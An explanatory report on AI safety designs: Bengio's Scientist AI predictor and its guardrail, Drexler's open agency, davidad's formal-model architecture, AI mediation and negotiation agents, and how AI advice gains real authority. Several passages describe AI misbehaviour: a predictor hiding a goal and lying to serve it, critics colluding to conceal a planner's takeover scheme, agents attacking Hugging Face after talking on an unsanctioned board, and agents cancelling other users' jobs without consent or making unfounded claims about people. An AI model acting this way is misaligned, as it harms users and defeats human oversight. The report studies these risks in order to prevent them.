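Consequence-invariance means that training never rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects the predictor, Q, because of what happens after people see an answer. This is meant to keep Q disinterested. Training may still penalize Q for disagreeing with the posterior, including on questions about the future.

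This rules out some common engineering practices. Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the best. If they chose the version whose public forecasts proved most accurate, they would favour one that announced 99 percent at the bank. Under consequence-invariance, they may compare versions only on the fixed records. They can add what happened at the bank to the data for a new training run, as one more observation. A company would find this rule hard to follow over many years, because customers normally choose a forecasting product by how accurate its past forecasts were.

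The paper also defines the property mathematically. Imagine relabelling possible futures that seemed equally likely beforehand, while leaving the past unchanged. If σ is such a relabelling and J is the training loss, then consequence-invariance requires

J(Q) = J(σQ)

The training must treat a predictor the same as a copy with the possible futures relabelled, so it cannot favour one of those futures over another. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, where forecasting a step to the right makes that step more likely. A predictor with this symmetry cannot pull the marker towards +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would pull it towards −5. But it can still pull the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore prevents steering towards many targets but not all, and Bengio and colleagues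 say the symmetry would be difficult to verify by observing a system's answers.

### Choosing which forecast to publish

A consequence-invariant predictor has no incentive to cause a run, yet the bank still has two forecasts that would come true. Scientist AI handles this by treating publication as an action with effects of its own. The predictor can estimate the chance of a run if the regulator publishes 10 percent, and again for any other number. A forecast q is consistent if

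q = Q(run | context, do(publish q))

where "do" marks something that people make happen, as opposed to something they observe. Both 10 and 99 percent pass. The scaffold around the predictor then chooses between them by its written criteria, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. That would select 10 percent. The choice still depends on somebody's values, but they are now in a rule that the regulator can read and change.

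Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose police close a riverside road whenever the forecast chance of a drowning there is at least 20 percent. The real chance is 1 percent with the road closed and 40 percent with it open, so any published forecast will be wrong. The paper would let the scaffold release the forecast with the smallest gap between it and the resulting chance. Here that forecast is 20 percent, although the resulting chance is 1 percent. The police would learn more from both conditional forecasts. A predictor that can model interventions can provide them, which also leaves the decision to the police.

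### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If the difference reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of someone asking whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance of success, but it also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

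The guardrail measures how much the answer changes the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of harm. This makes it sensitive to increases in rare harms. If the chance of harm were 1 percent without the answer and 30 percent with it, the answer would make the odds about 42 times higher. People choose both the harm and the threshold.

This arrangement assumes that withholding an answer is safe. That is usually true for a question about toxins, but withholding a flood forecast at the dam could lead to deaths. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis, and the river authority would have to compare the harm from answering with the harm from not answering.

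### The safety bound

Training that never rewards harm might still produce a harmful network by chance. Two networks can fit the records about equally well but make different mistakes, and one network's mistakes might be exactly the ones that allow harm. The paper's main theorem, Theorem 5.26, gives an upper bound on the probability of this.

Designers first name a harm H, such as the system escaping human oversight, and the largest added risk they will accept, A_safe. A predictor is "dangerous" if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. At every training step t,

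ν_t(dangerous predictors) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step t. For the right side, the paper groups predictors into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share in any band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the upper limit on that chance is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

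The proof takes only a few lines. The share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands cannot be higher. The full safety argument needs more than this:

- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss before training, so that R_shell is small.
- Training does not concentrate heavily on them, so that C_bad is small. Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect this.
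- Nobody has designed the starting probabilities or selected the records to steer the world towards harm.
- The exact posterior, used behind the same guardrail, would itself stay within A_safe over the whole period of use. Many individually acceptable answers could otherwise add up to an unacceptable risk.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 users might require it to miss 100 dangerous messages for each, or 10,000 in all. If 1 percent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

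The theorem does not assume independence, and the paper offers this figure only as an illustration. The figure is a poor guide to real networks, which often repeat a mistake wherever the same pattern appears. A predictor that had learned to treat affectionate messages as harmless might miss all 10,000. In the extreme case where one such error accounts for every miss, the share would be 1 percent. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the estimate can break down when harmful errors line up with directions in which the network can vary with little loss of accuracy. How often this happens is the most important open question about the bound.

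The comparison with random networks can also mislead. The bound compares a trained predictor with random networks that have a similar loss, whereas Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could achieve only by incredible luck. For a very accurate predictor, the comparison is with networks that happen to forecast almost as well, and nobody could generate enough random networks to find one. The share of these networks that are dangerous therefore has to be worked out from theory or estimated by indirect sampling. According to the paper, neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice, and tests could disprove a claim that R_shell is small but could not confirm it on their own.

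*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. It also leaves out agents built on top of the predictor, questions designed to trick it, and interactions between several predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee. For the river authority, the excluded mistakes may be the more familiar danger, since an outdated survey can lead to a flood even if the predictor has no hidden goals.

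### Predicting agents without becoming one

A predictor that forecasts a bank run has to model frightened customers and perhaps a fraudster who spreads rumours about the bank. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that training on human text brings back the original problem of a model that can play a malicious character.

The labels partly address this problem. An ordinary language model learns to continue the fraudster's message, while Scientist AI learns to estimate the probability that the fraudster wrote it and, separately, the probability that the bank is short of cash. It can therefore predict the fraudster's lies without lying to the user. But it would still be able to write as the fraudster. The paper argues that developers could in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions from a good Scientist AI, and it counts this as a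 strength because the design would lose none of a language model's knowledge. Whether the system writes as the fraudster would therefore depend on the scaffold.

A harder problem is that the network itself might contain a goal-seeking process that answers honestly except when a lie would serve its goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's statements or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which the training penalizes and the bound treats as rare. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in language. Researchers call uncovering such beliefs "eliciting latent knowledge," and Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution.

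*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), the published summary of a talk, makes the stronger claim that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, and that people can trust it when it is highly confident. The 2026 paper supports a weaker claim that, with enough training and if Q converges on the posterior, cases where Q is confident and the posterior is not should become rare among the questions people actually ask. Q could still give a confident wrong answer to a particular question.

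Those rare errors matter more once someone builds an agent around the predictor by adding a program that carries out whichever action the predictor rates highest. Bengio regards this as the next stage of the research and hopes to give the agent similar guarantees. He also warns that a capable agent trained separately from its guardrail could find the questions the guardrail gets wrong. Suppose the predictor rates one harmful plan in 100,000 as safe and excellent. A person who asks about ten plans will probably never see such a mistake, but a search through a million harmful plans would turn up about ten, all ranked near the top.

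Bengio proposes training the agent and the guardrail together in one network so that the agent does not learn to exploit answers the guardrail is unsure of. Until someone shows that this works, the safety argument is stronger for a system that answers a board's questions than for one that searches for actions by itself, even if both use the same predictor.

### Knowledge, cost and evidence

The same LessWrong essay argues that a passive predictor would be a weaker scientist because records of what happened often cannot show what caused what, and researchers find out by running experiments. A commenter replied that causes come before their effects and that people's causal language is usually right. The essay's author thought that relying on these would produce an index of existing knowledge rather than a scientist. But the training records can include the results of past experiments, which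 do carry causal information. Bengio adds that a good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would teach, and people or a separate system could then run it. Scientist AI can therefore still learn about causes, though probably more slowly than a system that experiments freely.

The cost is also uncertain. Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does for current models because the methods are similar. But the mathematical argument applies only to a predictor trained from scratch on labelled data. LawZero could adapt an existing language model for much less, but it would then have to show by experiment that the result is more honest. A company that used a full-sized Scientist AI to monitor its own model would need roughly twice the computing power. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics worry the approach may be less sound in practice than in theory and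 may arrive too late to matter.

There is no experimental evidence yet that the design works, and the 2026 paper contains no experiments. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed only two general accounts of Scientist AI and a study of existing language models. The study found that the models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This is relevant to testing because a model might use such signs to tell when it is in training, but the study didn't test the new design. According to LawZero (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026 for training and evaluating the system's core components. Bengio plans to start with models of fewer than 10 billion weights, which are small by current standards.

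The paper suggests testing whether such a predictor answers "is this true?" and "would people say this?" differently, and whether its probabilities stay the same when a question is translated or paraphrased. It also suggests training many predictors to a similar loss and searching among them for dangerous ones. An equally useful test would reuse Armstrong and O'Rourke's 26 companies, with profits that respond to forecasts strongly enough that any of several forecasts could come true. Researchers could train one group of predictors on fixed records and select another group by the accuracy of their published forecasts. If consequence-invariance matters as much as LawZero believes, only the second group should learn to push companies towards the most predictable result.

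## Generating plans and helping parties coordinate

A board can use a predictor to learn what would probably follow from a plan, but somebody still has to think of the plan. The staff of a river authority can draw up next week's water releases by hand. A ten-year programme to protect a town from floods is harder to plan, because it could combine higher embankments, farmland set aside to take floodwater, new drains and different rules for the dam. An AI system could search through thousands of combinations, but if it tries enough plans, it will also find some that its checker wrongly rates as safe.

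### Separate systems for separate roles

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposes dividing the work so that no single AI system plans, decides and acts. For the flood programme, the procedure might run like this:

1. The board states the goal and the limits, such as halving the risk of flooding within ten years for at most £40 million.
2. Several AI systems each draft several plans, most of which the authority will discard.
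3. Other AI systems criticize the plans. One checks the hydrology, one checks the costs and one looks for people who would lose land or income.
4. The board chooses a plan, with AI systems comparing and explaining the options.
5. Different systems carry out pieces of the plan, such as surveying an embankment or scheduling contractors, each with its own budget and deadline.
6. Monitoring systems compare the results with the plan, and the board revises it.

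Drexler calls this arrangement an open agency and contrasts it with a unitary agent, whose goals and plans may stay hidden inside one system. In an open agency, the planner must write the plan in a form that other systems can carry out, so the board can inspect it. Drexler considers the arrangement suited to slower work that needs many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. A single system can handle a narrow task with fast decisions, such as driving a car.

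The same model can fill several roles, even if it is highly capable. Drexler's *Role Architectures*, from March 2023, considers why anyone would split up a job that one model could do alone. He answers that a model this capable could also help design the roles and fill them, often with only a different prompt for each. The extra checks take computing time rather than paid staff time. Because no single proposal, evaluation or action carries much of the risk, people could use systems that usually do roughly what they want but occasionally make serious mistakes. People would still make the final choice, which Drexler calls "a human function".

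The main addition to an ordinary organisation's use of AI tools is a rule that the system that wrote a plan may neither approve it nor carry it out. A coding agent that plans a change, makes it and then reports that it works would break this rule by filling three roles at once.

### Why collusion should be difficult

Suppose an AI planner has acquired a goal of its own, and its flood plan includes remote-controlled gates that it could later take over. It can succeed only if every critic that notices this stays silent. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can readily avoid such collusion, even among superintelligent question-answering systems.

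The planner would have to signal its intention to the critics without alerting people, and each critic would have to expect some benefit from keeping quiet. Designers can make both less likely by using systems with different training, starting each task without any memory of earlier ones, closing the channels between systems and rewarding critics for the flaws they find. If ten critics each independently had an even chance of staying silent, all ten would do so about once in a thousand times. But ten copies that reasoned identically would all stay silent half the time.

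Copies of a model tend to behave alike when they see the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running on the same model had to share resources that could complete eight jobs. Groups running on one model, Sol, completed 6.0 jobs on average without any extra number, 5.1 when the researchers gave all nine agents the same extra number, and 7.3 when each agent got a different one. A second model also did best with different numbers, while a third made the same choice in every condition. An authority that shows the same papers to ten copies of one critic may therefore learn little more than it would from one copy.

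Closing the channels between systems can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The incident shows that designers cannot assume separate systems will stay separate, although it was not a test of Drexler's design, because the agents came from one company and were not there to expose each other.

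David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, finds Drexler's argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups. He sides with Yudkowsky on unrestricted contests between only two systems, where he expects collusion to become almost certain as the systems approach superintelligence. Dalrymple's own proposal relies less on critics.

### Checking plans against a formal model

In December 2022, davidad proposed the Open Agency Architecture, in which people state what they want in terms of a formal world model. Such a model is a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, precise enough for software to prove things about it. For the flood programme, experts and AI systems would first write down how water moves through the valley and how embankments fail. People would then set a requirement, for example that the chance of flooding the town must stay below 1 in 1,000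 a year. An AI planner would search for a plan and a proof that it meets the requirement, and a small, trusted program would check the proof.

This works without anyone trusting the planner, because a mistake or a trick in the proof would make the check fail. A better planner finds good plans faster, but it cannot make the checker accept a false proof. The model can also include a range of estimates where experts disagree. If they put an embankment's yearly chance of failure between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500, a plan that depends on that embankment has to pass at 1 in 500.

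People in the valley want different things, so researchers who want to build a simple version of the architecture have suggested adding a bargaining step. Each group rates the plans, and software looks for the one that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u is a group's rating of the plan and d is the rating it could expect if the talks failed. Suppose the town rates its favourite plan 10 and the farmers' favourite 2, and the farmers do the reverse. If a coin toss between the two favourites would settle failed talks, each group could expect 6. A compromise that the town rates 7 and the farmers rate 8 scores (7 − 6) × (8 − 6) = 2. Each favourite leaves one group below 6, so software would rule both out. Which plan scores best depends heavily on what happens when talks fail, and people should set that rule.

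A proof about the model is only as reliable as the model itself. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the requirements and assumptions, so people would need to examine those most carefully.

Nora Ammann now directs the British research programme that grew out of davidad's work, and he has become its technical adviser. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding it with £59 million. The programme began in 2024, aiming to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its plans. It has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, it cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for this work. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad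 expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities soon. The £18 million set aside for the team went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and still includes planning tools whose recommendations come with checkable guarantees, but it also aims to make AI safe to use in areas that now require human oversight at every step. A good enough proof could therefore be used to justify removing the person, as well as to help the person decide.

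### Whether one part contains the whole problem

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky reviewed in 2012 under an earlier name, objected to Drexler's services model. His objection applies equally to an open agency. He argued that if designers split AI into parts, either the parts lack the core of intelligence and cannot do anything important, or one part is generally intelligent and the designers face the whole alignment problem in that part. In the flood programme, that part would probably be the planner.

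Drexler replied that he had never assumed the components would be weak. The planner may be superintelligent, he argued, and safety comes from surrounding it with other capable systems under conditions that make collusion fragile. davidad conceded more, agreeing that the planning stage of his architecture would contain something like general intelligence, which formal requirements would direct toward the right goal. He also accepted that the architecture avoids the central problem, if that problem is building a system humanity could happily defer to forever. He meant the architecture as a compromise for a period when AI was advancing faster than alignment theory.

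Both sides expect at least one part to be very capable, but they disagree about whether anything outside it can judge its work. A proof or a rival model may be enough to check work on the flow of water through a gate. But nobody has a formal model that could support such a proof for a plan that depends on how voters, companies and neighbouring countries will react, and critics trained on the same human writing as the planner may miss the same problems. Soares's objection is therefore stronger the more a plan depends on people.

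An open agency could also go wrong even if no component is deceptive. A reader of Drexler's essay pointed out that every component benefits from a larger budget, so the whole agency could drift towards bigger budgets even if each component were mostly aligned. Another reader replied that logs would expose deception and that people would stop using a model caught lying, but this would not stop drift that involves no deception. Drexler notes in *Role Architectures* that people keep and spread the systems whose results appeal to them. If the authority renews the planners whose proposals the board accepts most often, it will gradually select planners that are good at winning votes. The authority could reduce this pressure by judging planners on something else, such as the accuracy of their cost estimates.

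There is some evidence that groups of AI agents can behave worse than their members. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which teams of agents ran simulated consulting and software firms. The teams were more effective than individual agents but less aligned, a difference that testing each agent separately would not reveal.

### Mediation

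Two authorities on opposite sides of a border cannot settle an argument by voting, as a board can, because neither can outvote the other. An AI system could help by informing each side privately, by drafting a common text, or by negotiating and binding its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) to an agreement. The first two kinds of help fit within an advisory limit.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how an AI system could explain the proposals to participants before they meet, test their assumptions and help them put their views into words. This would especially help people who struggle to argue their case. The researchers also warn that one-to-one coaching builds rapport, which makes manipulation easier.

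The best-known system for drafting a common text is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Groups of up to five people in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The software counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed people the top statements. Participants ranked them and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the machine produced revised statements for another vote. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

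The experiments involved 5,734 participants. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised drafts gave minority views somewhat more weight. The researchers also tested the system with parts removed and found that the predicted election contributed most to people's approval.

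That election also discards most drafts before anyone sees them, so the machine has some influence through the options it selects. If it predicts the preferences of some people less accurately, such as those who write in a non-standard dialect, it may discard drafts they would have liked. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

The method may not work as well for large groups. With 1,000 opinions, nobody can easily check whether a statement reflects what people wrote, and a system that seeks the widest approval may produce something bland. Tessler and colleagues propose splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone, so people could inspect the result at each level. They have not yet tested this.

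*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also relays a more basic criticism from Volpe, who argues that consensus is the wrong target. Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, saw consensus as a precondition of good discussion, not its goal. A mediator could draft both a vague statement that two river authorities can sign and a clear account of their disagreement, and the authorities may learn more from the account.

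### Agents that speak for absent people

People who use the Habermas Machine still have to write, read and vote. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested a public platform where an AI agent does this for them. The agent interviews its user and stores what it learns. It then joins discussions on its own schedule, writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one. The user can correct any of this later, and a weekly email points out the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

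Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the platform cannot distinguish them from users who were not paying attention. If AI were limited to advice, an agent's opinion would count only after the user had confirmed it. With this level of attention, most opinions would probably never count, and the platform would lose the scale it was built to achieve.

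The opinions were also suspiciously alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 began with the same four words. On a measure of similarity where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote by themselves averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on an interview about the topic. Only 33 opinions were based on interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, averaged 0.747. Buying Drexler's diverse planners from different companies may therefore also add less variety than the authority expects.

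Low and colleagues conclude that a group statement has to trade broad support against practical detail, but their evidence is mixed. They compared ten ways of writing a statement, using two AI judges to decide whether each agent would prefer the result to a standard draft. For the most specific statements, agents preferred the new version in 26 percent of clear cases according to one judge and 87 percent according to the other. If the second judge is right, a statement can be both specific and popular.

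### Agents that close the deal

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents make binding trades for 69 of its employees, as the company's *Project Deal* (2026) describes. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent received $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Participants rated the deals as fair, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

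Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45, compared with a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices.

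The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did, averaging 4.06 against 4.05 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Afterwards, participants saw the results of all four markets without knowing which was real. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. They may still have judged their own interests correctly, since getting the right item may matter more than saving $3. The participants were colleagues in a friendly market, and Anthropic cautions that companies would face very different incentives. But if people miss small losses when they can compare results side by side, they will find them even harder to spot in a real market.

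### One agent for everyone or one each

Each agent in Project Deal represented one person. Paliskara and colleagues compared that arrangement with a single agent that serves everyone. They built 77 scenarios in which users with different goals had to share something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's appointments, a group food order or the time left before a software release. In the teams described here, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The table shows results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

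| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

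As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent several times per session, although those sessions usually scored higher overall. In the food orders and bookings, more than half of the sessions with Claude teams included an unfounded claim about a person. An AI judge identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human ones.

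The gap does not seem inherent in having separate agents. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the teams to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's, though the single agent had not received these instructions. With the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Teams of every size improved, even when the lead could only give advice.

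A single agent has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. It sees what every user tells it, which two rival companies or governments would be unlikely to accept. It also has to decide whose loss matters less, and each user has only the agent's assurance that it decided fairly. The advisory lead suggests a compromise for the two river authorities. A shared system could draft a water allocation from whatever each side chose to disclose. Each side's own AI adviser could criticize the draft, and people on both sides would decide whether to accept it.

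### Proposing terms without accepting them

The simplest way to apply an advisory limit to negotiation is to let agents exchange offers but leave acceptance to the people they represent. This would catch some errors. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which he would presumably have declined if the agent had asked.

Requiring a person's approval would do less to prevent poor terms. The owner of the folding bike would see an offer of $38 with no reason to suspect that a better agent could have got $65. For the approval to mean more, the owner would need something to compare the offer with, such as recent prices, the offers the agent turned down or an estimate from a different model. The rule also doesn't cover what agents do before anyone accepts. An agent could still make false claims or cancel another user's work, so its permissions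 have to restrict those actions separately.

The group orders show how much the approver's knowledge matters. Agents often placed an order before they had read a message with someone's request. When the researchers reran failed sessions, Opus 5 teams kept the request 46 percent of the time with no changes and 47 percent when only a lead agent could place the order. The figure rose to 73 percent when software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The approver was an AI agent in both cases, but a person who approved an order without seeing the request would do no better.

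Requiring human approval also makes agreements harder to complete. If each party independently approves 90 percent of drafts, a two-party deal goes through 81 percent of the time and a sixteen-party deal only 19 percent. Offers may expire while someone who must approve them is asleep. A party can also let its agent win concessions and then refuse to sign without one more. Negotiators can limit this tactic by agreeing that drafts are not binding and that both sides must answer by the same deadline.

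For small and frequent decisions, people could accept terms in advance. The seller might authorize any price above $50, and the two authorities might let their systems exchange up to a fixed volume of water each day at an agreed price. For those trades, the agents would be making binding deals, which goes beyond a strict advisory limit. People would still decide how much water the systems may exchange, and they could reserve any change to the treaty for themselves.

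## How advice can become the decision

A river authority can reserve every decision to release water for its board and still end up with an AI system that in effect makes most of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, explains how a manager can likewise keep formal authority while real authority passes to a subordinate. Real authority tends to go to whoever knows enough to tell a good option from a bad one.

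In their model, a principal has to pick one of several projects. Some would be disastrous, so a principal who cannot tell them apart would rather do nothing than guess. The principal finds out which project is best with probability E, and an adviser finds out with probability e. An informed principal picks its own favourite. An uninformed principal follows the adviser whenever the adviser is informed, which happens with probability

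(1 − E) × e

Suppose the board understands the release plans well enough to judge for itself in 20 percent of cases, while the AI finds a good plan in 90 percent. The board then follows the AI in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of cases. In the remaining 8 percent, neither has an answer, and the gates stay as they are.

The harm this does depends on how closely the AI's interests match the board's. If the AI's favourite plan is also the board's best plan 95 percent of the time, the board adopts a plan it would not have chosen in only 3.6 percent of cases, and its five members save a lot of reading time. If the two plans match 60 percent of the time, this happens in 28.8 percent of cases.

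Agreement also affects how hard the board studies the plans. If the board's best plan is worth 1 and any other plan is worth nothing, studying them adds 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.15, when agreement is 95 percent, and 0.46 when it is 60 percent. A board with a good adviser therefore has a sensible reason to stop studying, but it will then be badly prepared if a software update changes which plans the AI favours.

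In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. In the 1997 model, principals always know when they are uninformed, but people who take advice from AI often believe they reached the answer themselves.

### Choosing and ordering the options

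If the AI drafts 400 release plans and shows a board only five, it has already rejected the other 395, because the board cannot vote for plans it never sees. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader gives the everyday example of a recruiter who approves a hire from a shortlist that software drew up. The recruiter can check the people on the list but has no reason to think about anyone else.

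AI companies filter their own safety monitoring in this way. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems filter and summarize the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts, or one in 2,000. The reviewers could judge all 50 correctly and still miss the most important transcript because the filter had removed it.

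The plans on a list can also affect which one is ranked first. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI model that assigns probabilities to the options a user gives it. When the researchers added a clone of an existing option to questions about sorting messages to a bank, Jev's top choice changed in 15 percent of cases, and in 31 percent of contested ones. Adding another kind of option instead changed it in 5 to 6 percent of cases. Accuracy barely changed, because the new choices corrected errors about as often as they introduced them. An authority that checked only accuracy would therefore miss the problem, and the ranking of two closely matched plans might depend on whether someone had listed a third that resembled one of them.

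Even a complete list directs attention. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who worked with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a small sample, but the result makes sense if readers look less carefully at areas the software hasn't marked.

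### Framing and defaults

The AI can say that Plan B has a 98 percent chance of keeping the town dry, or that it has a 2 percent chance of flooding the town. Both statements are true, but extensive research that Park cites shows that such differences in wording change people's choices.

The wording of a question can also change the advice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, and described the same results as either gains or losses. The loss wording raised the probability that Jev assigned to the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points, but lowered it by about 11 points in an edited version of the scenario. Jev still selected the certain option in almost every response, so a board that saw only its recommendation would have noticed little. The board could have been badly misled if it had used the percentages to judge how close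 the decision was.

People may not be able to rely on an AI adviser to correct for poor presentation, either. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which AI agents responded to presentation cues much more strongly than people did. A supplier's cleverly arranged brochure might influence the AI's ranking more than it would the board.

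The first number people see can also influence their judgement. In one of the experiments Requarth describes, estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience valued homes after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as strongly as they influenced undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

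An AI's advice can take effect by default, without persuading anyone. If the agenda says that the top-ranked plan takes effect at six o'clock unless a member objects, the AI's plan takes effect if members are too busy to object. The board can still veto the plan, but its approval is no longer required.

### Experts and an adviser with a hidden preference

Automation bias is easiest to measure where there is a right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, rating about 46 percent of scans correctly, compared with about 82 percent when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 20 and 80 percent.

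Many board decisions have no answer that everyone would accept as right. Companies usually assume that experts still make these decisions when an AI agent does the rest of the work, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service. Each specialist worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and then recommended whether to expand the service or end it.

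The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent, but had not defined productivity. According to a Chinese report on the study, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the analysts faced four choices:

- whether to measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms before and after they joined, or to compare members with non-members and adjust for their differences
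- whether to estimate the effect on farms that had joined or on all farms
- whether to count every farm equally or give larger farms more weight

Both options were defensible each time, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change the recommendation.

For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly. It could not falsify data and had to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The coin flip also provided the control condition, because the researchers could compare people whose agents favoured different options.

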